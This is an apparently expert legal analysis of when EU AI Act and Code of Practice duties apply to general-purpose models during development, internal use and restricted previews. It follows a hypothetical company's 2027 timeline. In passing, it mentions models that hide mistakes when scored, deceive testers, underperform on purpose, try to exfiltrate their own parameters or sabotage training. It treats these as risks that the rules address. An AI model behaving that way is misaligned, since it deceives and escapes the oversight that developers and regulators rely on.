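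The notice is then a special rule that prevails over the general one. The Act's wording gives this reading some support, because the legislators clearly knew how to write an early duty. The notice under Article 52 and the appointment of an EU representative under Article 54 can both fall due before release, while Articles 53 and 55 contain no such duties. The notice also interferes very little with research.

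The word "development" in Article 55 would still have some meaning if the article applied only after a model is placed on the market. Companies continue to train models that are already on the market, and the article would cover risks from that later training. The recitals under which providers should act throughout a model's entire lifecycle could refer to the same period.

But it would be odd for "development" to mean mainly development after release in a list that continues with placing on the market and use. On this reading, a company that releases a model on 1 September also has no duty on 31 August to have evaluated it. The next day, it must have a state-of-the-art evaluation with adversarial testing, which takes weeks. The company would either break the law on the day of release or get a grace period that the Act doesn't mention.

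The reading is also less literal than its defenders claim. If "does not apply" were absolute, Article 2(8) would also remove the notice required by Article 52. Defenders make an exception for Article 52 because its wording is specific, but the same argument could be made for Article 55(1)(b).

### The duties run through the model's whole life

The European Commission's guidelines come closest to the view that the duties for a model meant for the market apply from the start. The Commission wants the provider to work on systemic risks throughout the model's life, and to do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. This company would have to do that work from 15 April, when its model passed the compute threshold.

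Two recitals support this. Under recital 114, providers should take measures along the model's entire lifecycle, and recital 115 applies the same to cybersecurity, "if appropriate". Pistillo points out that the Code of Practice is more explicit and includes development before a model goes on the market. He treats the duties that providers may have before a public release as separate from his own question of whether the Act covers internal use at all.

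The best argument for applying security duties before release is practical, because thieves can copy a model's parameters while it is still in the laboratory. If they do so in May, they have nearly everything they could have stolen at a September release. A security duty that starts in September may therefore come months too late to protect the company's customers from criminals' use of the model. It also makes little sense for a law to list risks from development but require nothing to be done about them until development is over.

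Those who think the duties apply before release have to read the exclusions narrowly. They can argue that Article 3(63) excludes only prototypes and experiments, and that the main training run of a commercial product is neither. The guidelines do distinguish the large run from the smaller experimental runs before it. Recital 97 also supports this reading, because it excludes models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and a company that trains a model in order to sell it arguably has another purpose from the first day.

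Recital 25 is the main obstacle to the whole-life reading. It expressly puts product-oriented research, testing and development outside the Act before release, and a company preparing a model for sale is a clear example. Under the whole-life reading, Article 2(8) would still protect the developer of a hiring tool, because it covers systems as well as models. For general-purpose models, it would protect little beyond small experiments and models that nobody planned to sell. The exception in Article 3(63), which concerns only general-purpose models, would lose most of its use.

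The reading also makes the duties depend on whether a company intends to release its model. A company may train a model before deciding whether to release it, or may decide to release it and later change its mind. It isn't clear whether the duties would then lapse, or what would happen to an earlier breach.

The guidelines are not entirely uniform. They require a risk assessment under Article 55 for "each model", but documentation under Article 53 for "each model placed on the market", which may mean that only a released model needs documentation. According to the guidelines, the AI Office also encourages "close informal cooperation" during training. That is mild language for an authority that believes binding duties already apply, although it may reflect how the Office prefers to work.

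### The duties fall due at release and look back

On the remaining reading, a duty can cover work done before the duty takes effect. In June the company's only duty is to give the notice. All the other duties take effect on 1 September, and the company's documents and risk assessment must then cover how it built the model.

Article 53 already covers work done before its documentation is due, since documentation due in September has to describe training done in April. Article 55(1)(b) can be read the same way. It requires an assessment of systemic risks "including their sources", a phrase that sets no starting date, and it lists development as one possible source.

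Recital 25 also supports this idea. It exempts product-oriented research, but adds that an AI system resulting from that research must still comply when it is placed on the market or put into service. That sentence mentions only systems, but the same reasoning would suit models. Product law usually works this way too.

An example shows how this differs from the notice-only reading. In May, the company's testers find that the model hides its mistakes whenever cues suggest it is being scored, and they trace the habit to a reward used in fine-tuning. If Article 55 covers work done before release, the company can delay dealing with the problem, but the assessment it needs on 1 September must cover the habit and its cause. If the duties cover only what happens from release onward, the company could start assessing the model on the release date and leave out the earlier fine-tuning.

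This reading gives effect to more of the text than the others do. Article 2(8) exempts laboratory work from the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the word "development" in Article 55 has an effect, and the word "once" in recital 97 can keep its meaning. Article 52 remains an exception, as it does under the notice-only reading.

If the Article 55 duties start only at release, the main gap is security. A company can document its training run and test a finished model afterwards, but it cannot retroactively protect a model that was left unsecured during development. This reading would deprive recital 115 of much of its force, because "the entire model lifecycle" would cover only the period after release, although "if appropriate" gives a court some room. It would also weaken the word "continuously" in recital 114. And if a model did damage in testing and the company then abandoned it, the duties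 would never apply.

It also contradicts the Commission on dates. If no Article 55 duty can apply before release, the date a model passes the compute threshold would often matter only for notifying the Commission.

### The company's summer under each reading

| Situation | Only the notice | Whole life | Due at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sends no notice by mid-March | Breach | Breach | Breach |
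| It keeps no record of its training in April | No breach yet, but it needs the record on 1 September | Probably a breach | No breach yet, but it needs the record on 1 September |
| It protects the model badly in May | No breach | Breach | No breach, unless the weakness lasts until release |
| It does no risk assessment during testing in June | No breach | Breach | No breach, but the assessment must be ready on 1 September |
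| It abandons the model in August | It only ever owed the notice | It owed the risk duties from mid-April until then | It only ever owed the notice |

The table uses the Commission's deadline for the notice.

Of the three readings, the release reading probably fits the wording of the articles best. It explains why the Act mentions development in one place and exempts it in another, without ignoring recital 25. But it deals poorly with stolen or escaped models, which are among the main reasons for having rules on systemic risk. A court that gave more weight to the purpose of Article 55 than to its wording could well side with the Commission, at least on cybersecurity.

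A company planning its summer work cannot wait for the Court of Justice to decide which reading is correct. If it follows the reading that applies the duties throughout the model's life, it will also comply under the others, and it would have to do much of the work before September anyway. The extra burden comes mostly from starting earlier. The company has to secure the model from the start of training and assess the risks while it is still changing the model, so it will have to repeat some of that work on the version it releases.

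## A model used only inside the company that built it

From May to September, the company in the example has a trained model that it isn't selling yet, and its own engineers will want to use it. Other developers have done the same. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 before finishing its training, and use of the snapshots spread over time.

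Developers' in-house models are often better than the ones they sell. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Pistillo cites the report's finding that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies.

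Developers may also keep some models in-house for good. Pistillo distinguishes these from models that a company first uses internally and releases later.

California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The AI Act has no such provision, so companies have to work out from its definitions whether it covers internal deployment (a developer's in-house use of its own model or system).

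### How internal use can fall under the Act

Pistillo, who wrote in May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus, works through the provisions that could apply. The main ones are these.

| Provision | When it could apply to internal use | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | The developer puts a system into service for its own use in the Union | The system |
| Article 2(1)(a), read with recital 97 | The developer has built its own model into that system | The model too |
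| Article 2(1)(b) | A deployer established or located in the Union uses the system | Use of the system |
| Article 2(1)(c) | The developer runs the system abroad, and someone uses its output in the Union | The system |

The Act's definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between systems for customers and systems for staff, and "putting into service" expressly includes supply for the provider's own use. A US developer that gives its European office access to an internal coding agent has arguably put a system into service, even if it never sells the agent. It is less clear what "in the Union" requires when an engineer in Dublin uses an agent that runs on servers in Virginia.

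On its own, this changes little for a coding agent, because most duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk systems. It would matter more if the developer used its own model to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use. For other internal systems, the main consequence is that recital 97 can make the duties for models apply.

One argument for covering internal models relies on *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market when a system containing it is put into service. To make a model useful to its engineers, a company builds it into a system with an interface, tools and permission to read and change files. On this argument, the company puts that system into service when it lets staff use it. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument. It would cover nearly all internal models, since nearly every useful deployment involves a system.

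Pistillo also considers an argument that doesn't require an AI system. A company places a model on the market by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and the EU's regulation on goods linked to deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as a commercial activity. By analogy, a developer could place a model on the market by supplying it to itself. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and it would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service. His doubt seems right, because a market normally involves at least two parties.

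The provision on deployers could apply when a foreign developer's staff in the EU use an internal tool. Pistillo suggests that the staff might be the deployers. Their employer is probably the more natural deployer, since they use the tool under its authority, but an employer that is an Irish subsidiary would also satisfy the provision.

### The Commission's example of internal processes

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lists nine examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. Eight are ordinary ways of reaching customers, such as downloads, cloud services and mobile apps. The ninth is a company's internal use of a model, if its customers couldn't get a product or service without the process ("essential" is the Commission's word) or if the process affects people's rights in the Union.

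The Commission seems to have derived this example from an exception in recital 97. Under the exception, the model duties don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. The guidelines invert this exception by treating a model as on the market if either condition fails.

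A company that doesn't qualify for the exception in recital 97 isn't automatically covered by the rule, which concerns a model built into a system that the company supplies or puts into service. The guidelines deal with that situation separately and treat the internal use as sufficient by itself. The difference rarely matters in practice, since staff nearly always use a model through a system, but a company contesting the example in court would raise it.

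The ninth example is also vague about geography. The other eight all specify the Union market, but this one mentions the Union only in connection with people's rights. Read alone, it would cover a process in Texas that is essential to a product sold only in Brazil. The Commission can't have meant that, and it says companies should read the examples together with the Act's definitions. Some link to the Union market must therefore be required, but the guidelines don't specify what kind. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the example without clarifying it.

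"Essential" has no definition either. It could mean that the company couldn't provide the product without the process, or merely that the process contributes something important.

### Reasons to think internal models are outside

Article 2(1)(a) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page makes the same distinction. If the legislators had wanted to cover models that a company merely uses, they could have extended the wording about putting into service to include them. Pistillo speculates that the legislators saw no need to, because recital 97 already dealt with the matter.

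This argument relies heavily on a recital. Pistillo rejects a broad exemption for researchers in recital 109 because a recital cannot override an article, and a developer could use the same reasoning against him here. He answers that a recital can still help to interpret an article, as the Court of Justice held in 1989. A court would have to decide whether recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means or extends it to cover a tool used only inside the company.

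Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them would be strange, because the Act would then cover a developer's internal system built on a narrow, fairly weak model but not one built on its most capable model. This result arises only if the systems are excluded along with the models. A court could hold that the coding agent is in scope as a system while the model inside it has not yet reached the market. That would remove much of the strangeness, although the developer would have no duty under Article 55 to assess the model's systemic risks.

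The next sentence of recital 97 says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission's 2024 explanation of the recital takes this to mean that such models cannot benefit from the exception for internal processes. This is the better reading, because the sentence would otherwise add nothing, and because the reason it gives, the potentially significant harm from these models, holds whether or not the company sells them. A company could argue that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply anyway, and that the exception is just as emphatic, since it says the duties should "in any case" not apply.

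Even without the exception, a model is in scope only if the developer has placed it on the EU market in some way, so it matters where staff use the model and what for.

### A coding agent for staff in Dublin

Suppose the company is American and, on 1 June, gives the engineers in its Dublin office a coding agent that runs on the new model. Under recital 97, the company has then put its own system into service in the Union and placed the model on the market, three months before the first sale. The exception doesn't apply, because the company trained the model with 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the model therefore presumably has systemic risk.

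If so, the company needed an EU representative before 1 June, and its technical documentation, risk assessment and security measures in place by that date. From then on, it would have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The start of sales on 1 September wouldn't count as a new placing on the market, because only the first supply does.

The company might argue that the research exemption applies because its engineers are still testing the model. That would be convincing if 20 engineers tried the agent for two weeks and reported its mistakes to the developers, but much less so if 400 engineers used it to write their daily code. No fixed point separates a trial from ordinary use, and developers often mix the two. Anthropic, for example, described the early snapshots of Opus 4.6 as being for "provisional internal use and evaluation".

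Counting internal use as market placement is also awkward because, on this timetable, the company would have to publish its summary of the training content in June for a model that no customer can use. Competitors would then learn that the model exists.

The transitional rules give developers until August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. If internal use counts as placing on the market, a developer whose Dublin staff began using a model in July 2025 could claim the extra time, even if it first sold the model that autumn. This would be more awkward for the Commission, which would probably resist the claim but would need to explain why internal use starts the duties and doesn't qualify the model for the grace period.

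A smaller model, such as one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that the Commission had not designated, could benefit from the exception. If the agent only tidied up internal spreadsheets, the exception would probably apply. If it wrote and repaired the software behind the company's paid chatbot, the Commission could call that process essential to the service. The company would answer that its engineers could do the work by hand, as they used to, but this argument would become weaker as they handed over more of the work. If managers used the agent to rate the engineers' performance, the process would affect people's rights, so the exception would not apply, even if the agent was unimportant to the chatbot.

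Of the internal uses considered here, this one is the most likely to fall under the Act. The company can easily avoid that risk by not giving its Dublin office access to the tool until the model goes on sale. Staff in San Francisco can use it in the meantime.

### A research agent that runs only in California

Now suppose that only staff in California use the agent. It designs experiments, runs them and suggests changes to the training method, and the company uses the results to build its next commercial model, which it will sell in the EU. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, counts this kind of automated AI research among the most consequential uses of internal models. Pistillo mentions an early version that already exists, AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres, chip design and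 AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on.

The company hasn't put this agent into service in the Union, so the model doesn't count as placed on the market under recital 97. Article 2(1)(c), which covers AI systems whose output is used in the Union, is more likely to apply. In Pistillo's example, a foreign developer runs a research system abroad and shares its findings with staff in the EU, who then use them. Similarly, if the California team sent the agent's findings to a research group in Paris, the agent could fall under the Act as a system. But Article 2(1)(c) mentions only systems, so it wouldn't trigger the duties for the model.

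If the findings never leave California, anyone claiming that the Act applies would have to argue that the next commercial model is itself the agent's output. Recital 12 describes output as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A better training method could be a recommendation, but a model later trained with that method is at least one step removed from the recommendation. If the Act covered every system that helped design something sold in Europe, it would apply to much of the world's software development.

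The Commission could instead rely on its own example and argue that the research agent is essential for providing the next model. That may well be true of how the company works, but the definition of placing on the market requires supply for use on the Union market, and the company has supplied the research model only to its own staff in California.

The company could also rely on Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research before release. The drafters presumably meant a prototype that people study, but the wording fits a model that does research at least as well. However, recital 110 lists models training other models as a systemic risk, which would be odd if training other models excluded a model from Article 3(63). Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting work on a model before its deployment, not the research a deployed model produces. Article 2(6) wouldn't help the company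 either, because the research serves a product.

The company probably won't need any of these exemptions, since nothing clearly brings the research model within the Act. The research model may be the company's most capable, but the AI Office would learn of it mainly through the next model it helps develop. Article 55 covers risks from that next model's development, so its provider should consider whether the research model could have introduced a hidden flaw. If the provider has signed the Code of Practice, its Model Report also describes in general terms how it plans to use other AI models to develop the new model further.

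### A finished model that the company withholds

Suppose instead that the August tests show the company's new model deceives its testers, and the company cancels the release. It should already have notified the Commission in March. If the parameters are now in storage and only the safety team examines them, there is little basis for further duties, because the company hasn't supplied the model to anyone and the safety team's work is research or testing. The Commission's view is that the duties run through a model's whole life. On that view, they may have applied while the company still planned to sell the model, and it isn't clear whether cancelling the release ends them. Article 52 doesn't require the company to tell the AI Office that it has cancelled the release.

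A company that decides not to sell an expensive model may still use it internally. If the Dublin engineers use it, the case is the same as that of the coding agent, and the decision not to sell makes no difference. The company would also struggle to argue that the model is harmless in-house after judging it too risky for customers. If only the staff in California use it, the Act probably doesn't apply.

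A developer that uses its riskiest model only internally, outside the EU, could therefore have fewer duties than one that sells a safer model in Europe. That is normal for a product-safety law, which doesn't usually cover machines that a manufacturer keeps in a foreign workshop. It makes less sense for rules on systemic risk, because an AI agent in California can reach computers in Europe without being exported. Andrš raises the question of internal models because, according to OpenAI, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

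Some of the Commission's powers are also poorly suited to such a model, because a company cannot withdraw or recall a model it never supplied. The sensible precautions would be to store the parameters securely and limit what the model can access.

### Release to a few partners

A developer can also let a few outsiders use a model without offering it to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had far-reaching hacking abilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave a preview version to a small group of mostly US companies so that they could fix software weaknesses before a wider release, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

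The Act doesn't set a minimum number of customers for placing a model on the market. A developer that gives one bank in Frankfurt access to a model as part of the developer's business has placed it on the market, even if the bank pays nothing. The European Commission also counts copying a model onto a single customer's own computers. A "private preview" with an EU partner therefore counts too. A developer that sells a version with strong safeguards in the EU and reserves a less restricted version of the same model for partners abroad has also placed that model on the EU market.

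A preview limited to US companies is a harder case. The model still enters the EU market if a partner builds it into a product for Europeans. If an American partner has engineers in Munich and the developer allows them to log in, some of the use takes place in the Union even though the contract is American. That looks like supply for use on the Union market.

A partner might also use the model in the US to find a flaw and then send the repaired software to European customers. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* asks whether the EU has any remit over Mythos and mentions the provision on output used in the Union, but the law firm finds it unclear how that provision applies. A patch written by the model is plausibly content, and therefore output. Even if it is, the provision would cover the system that produced the patch and would not make the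 developer subject to the duties for models.

The Commission's public statements about Mythos don't settle the question. On 17 April, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice and that the Code included an obligation to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. This is the broadest of the statements, but it relies on a voluntary code, and Regnier didn't say that Mythos was on the EU market. He also told Politico that the Commission was examining the implications under EU law, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

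In May, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. That suggests the Commission expected its powers to cover the model. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told MEPs that the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability on the European market. Such a restriction would have little effect on a model available only in the US.

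In a July press release, the European Commission (2026) said that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. This duty applies only before a release in the EU. There is no publicly known Commission decision on whether Anthropic's restricted release counted as a release in the EU.

Access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, may have changed the answer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the agency had access to the newer Mythos 5 by September. It did not have the latest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine.

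ENISA is in the EU, and free supply counts if it is part of a commercial activity. If the agency uses Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in real software, as the American partners do, Anthropic has arguably placed the model on the EU market. If ENISA only evaluates the model, its access looks more like testing before release. The Commission has a practical reason not to insist on the stricter view, because developers would be less willing to give EU bodies early access if that triggered every duty in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a blueprint for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The blueprint would be a good place to specify which kinds of access count as placing a model on the market.

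## A Code of Practice signatory preparing a release

Suppose the company withholds its new model from its Dublin office and from partners in Europe until sales start on 1 September 2027, so that those sales are the model's first supply in the EU. Suppose it has also signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. It then has deadlines between March and September that do not appear in any article of the Act, and it has promised to manage the model's risks while still training it.

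These promises are in the Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In the chapter's first recital, signatories accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, before the model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act itself imposes duties that early, but a signatory can hardly tell the AI Office that its work on risk starts only at release.

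The AI Office is unlikely to accept a signatory's argument that the chapter doesn't cover models used for development before release. The argument would rest on Article 3 of the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model leaves out such models and prevails where the chapter uses that term. But this reading would leave much of the chapter without effect, and signatories accept that they should interpret every commitment in light of its purpose.

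### The Framework, due in April

The Framework covers the whole company rather than one model. Under Measure 1.1, the company's Framework must take account of the models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. It sets out when the company will test a model during development and how the company will decide whether the risks are acceptable. The company must also state in the Framework whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to go ahead.

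The Framework also includes a forecast for each risk that the company measures in levels, or "tiers". The company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as the company explains its assumptions. This forecast is probably the most useful information the AI Office receives before a release, because it concerns models that don't exist yet.

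The company must confirm the Framework by obtaining all the internal approvals it needs. It must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If it sends the notice on 15 March, the four weeks end on 12 April, before the two-week limit on 18 August. The two-week limit would come first only if the company released the model less than six weeks after the notice.

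A company that notifies early has to finish its Framework earlier. If it sent the notice on 1 March, the day it foresaw passing the threshold, the Framework would be due on 29 March. This slightly disadvantages companies that notify promptly, but it affects only newcomers. A signatory that already has a Framework from an earlier model just has to keep it up to date.

The company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted Framework, and to every update, within five business days of confirming it. It reassesses the Framework every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate. Such reasons can include a planned change in how it develops models or a near miss (a serious incident that could have happened but did not), even one involving another company's similar model.

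The Framework must also set out who is responsible for the risks. Commitment 8 divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The chapter presumes the following arrangement to be sufficient. A board committee oversees the work, and an executive such as the head of research owns the risks that research creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management and must not also run research or product development. An internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

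The Framework must include this allocation, so the company has to decide by 12 April who can object to a training run that ends on 2 May. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, focuses on how responsibilities are divided because that part most needs clarification, and gives providers a detailed checklist.

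### The calendar from March to September

The dates below assume that the company uses all the time it has and that no public holidays intervene.

| Date | What the company does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Foresees that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Nothing yet |
| 15 March | Sends the notice | The notice, with the compute estimate |
| 1 April | Starts pre-training | Nothing |
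| 12 April | Confirms the Framework | Nothing yet |
| 15 April | Passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing |
| 19 April | Gives access to the Framework | The full Framework |
| April to August | Tests the model at its own trigger points, protects the parameters and keeps records | Updates to the Framework, if any |
| By 31 August | Finishes the full risk assessment and decides whether to release | Nothing |
| 1 September | Releases the model | The Model Report, or an interim version |
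| 22 September | Finishes any delayed report | The full Model Report, if the company delayed it |
| 1 March 2028 | Updates the report, if the model is among its most capable on the market | The updated Model Report |

The AI Office therefore receives two scheduled documents before release, neither of which contains test results for this model. From 19 April to 1 September, it may hear nothing more unless the company changes its Framework, has to report an incident or chooses to contact it. The company keeps records during those months and, under Measure 10.1, must be able to show the AI Office on request how it assessed the risks and what it decided.

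### Testing a model that is still changing

During development, Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable trigger points. These can be automated and don't have to meet the scientific standards for the full assessment. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or the point when new users get access or the model gets a new tool. The company chooses its trigger points and has to justify them in the Framework.

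Suppose the company tests the model after every 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. At 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day, the model is due for a test about once a week, on 8, 15, 22 and 29 April. The company might also test it before staff in California start using the coding agent. Alternatively, it could test only at the end of pre-training and again after fine-tuning. The chapter doesn't rule this out if the company can justify it, but the company would learn of a dangerous ability only after finishing the run that produced it.

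If a quick test finds something worrying, the company has to test more broadly or more deeply, or carry out the full process early. Otherwise it can leave the full process until shortly before release. It then identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Four risks are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
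- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers

The tests for this assessment must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce. Testers should have enough access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They must try to bring out the model's full abilities and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time for most risks and methods.

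Qualified outsiders must normally test the model too. If the company can't find any, it must have searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. For a release on 1 September, a test lasting 20 business days would have to start by 4 August, and a call of the same length before it would have to open by 7 July. These dates leave no time to choose the evaluators, fix what they find or write the report, so in practice the company should start looking in May or June.

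The company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not introduce any materially different way for the harm to occur. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which is easy to get if it built that model, but a newcomer will rarely know enough about a competitor's.

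### When the company has to stop

Under Measure 4.2, the chapter's strictest rule on development, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls this a go/no-go decision in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the Code.

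The company itself defines what level of risk is acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, it must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must explain how these tiers keep the risks acceptable and leave a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.

Suppose the company's highest cyber tier is a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, and its Framework forecasts such a model for 2028. In July 2027, the new model succeeds in three of 20 attempts. The rule also covers risks that will foreseeably soon become unacceptable. Before it continues fine-tuning, the company therefore has to take whatever measures will keep the risks acceptable, such as removing the model's access to certain tools, and then assess the risks again.

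Under this rule, the company may continue development only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the only full assessment with a deadline is the one before release. In May, the company has little evidence beyond its quick tests and forecasts. The sensible interpretation is that it may continue as long as this evidence gives no reason to expect unacceptable risks. The choice of trigger points therefore matters, because a company that seldom tests is less likely to find a reason to stop.

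The rule's specific measures also concern release more than training. They include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. They don't include pausing a training run, although the rule's first sentence requires a pause if nothing else makes the risks acceptable.

### Protecting parameters before release

Under Commitment 6, the company must protect the model against theft and unauthorised access throughout its life. The commitment ends only when the company publishes the parameters for download or securely deletes them. If the company cancels the release in August and keeps the model in storage, it must still protect the model.

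The company first defines which attackers it wants to be able to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The chapter counts AI models as possible insiders because a model could try to copy its own parameters out of the company or sabotage its training.

For unreleased parameters, the chapter lists measures such as these:

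- a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts if someone copies parameters to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and in transit
- reviews at least every six months of who and what has access
- background checks on staff who could reach the parameters
- sandboxes, isolated computing environments that make it harder for a model to get out

The company can replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same aim. It can also phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable.

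The chapter makes an exception for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. The chapter compares individual versions of models, so a half-trained version in early April may well be exempt even if the finished model in May is not. A company that relied on the exception would have to notice when its model overtook the best downloadable one and have the protections ready by then, so protecting the model from the first day is probably easier.

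The chapter doesn't specify whether a model is "inferior" if it is worse than a downloadable one at most things but better at virology. Given the exception's purpose, it shouldn't cover such a model, since the virology capability may be what a thief wants. The exception also applies only to the Code, so Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity, although the adequate level may be fairly low for a weak model.

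### What the Model Report reveals

The company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model. In the report, the company explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what could change that conclusion. It also describes the safeguards and their limits, and includes the test results with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

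Several parts of the report cover the months before release. The company has to explain how it decided to proceed with development and how people have used the model so far, including to build, oversee or test other models. If the California staff used it from June to design training experiments, the AI Office should find out on 1 September. The company must also report discoveries that change the wider risk picture, such as a much more efficient architecture or signs that humans can no longer easily follow the model's written reasoning.

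In the report, the company also describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. For a report of 1 September, that period runs until 1 March 2028. It also explains how later and more advanced models may differ and what new safeguards it plans for them. The AI Office has to treat these plans as subject to change, so a company that changes them in November hasn't necessarily misled anyone.

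The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 September, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, it must provide an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk picture. The interim report doesn't have to cover the model's use in building other models or the six-month plans, so the AI Office might not learn about the California agent until three weeks after release. The extension applies only to the report, and the company still has to complete its risk assessment before it starts selling.

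If the company cancels the release, it does not have to provide a Model Report. The staff in California could keep using the model, and the Framework would cover that use only in general terms. The report on the company's next model might mention some of that use when describing how that model was developed.

### What three signatories disclose about development

The public sees much less than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive details. California's Senate Bill 53 has done more to make the frameworks public. It requires large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explained when it published its own in December 2025.

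OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both laws and is the company's public summary of its Framework under the Code. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for risks from a model getting around oversight, "in some cases internally". That is narrower than the Code, whose rule on acceptable risk covers the development and use of every model with systemic risk. The full version held by the AI Office may cover more.

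OpenAI's trigger points also show how much freedom signatories have. OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. The summary doesn't mention a trigger tied to training compute or to first use by staff, but it does tie continued development and internal use to acceptable risk, "where applicable".

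The summary seems to fall short of the Code in two places. The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, as for the other three listed risks, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and publishes no tiers for it. The Code also excuses a signatory from a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. OpenAI applies this exception if the capabilities haven't "materially" changed, and doesn't mention tendencies or access to tools.

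OpenAI has since given development and internal use more attention. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for each stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. When staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. For external users, it adds protection against misuse. This approach is closer to the Code's idea of managing risk throughout a model's life, but the document describes current practice and is not part of the Framework summary.

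Anthropic (2026) says it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with Senate Bill 53 and other regulation, and its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to set out what it considers best practice. Every three to six months, it also publishes Risk Reports explaining whether it should continue developing and deploying its models given the risks. These reports, which independent outsiders can review, address the question in Measure 4.2 more directly than OpenAI's summary does, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a release to publish them. But Anthropic lists them among its voluntary practices, so it could presumably drop them more easily than a commitment under the Code.

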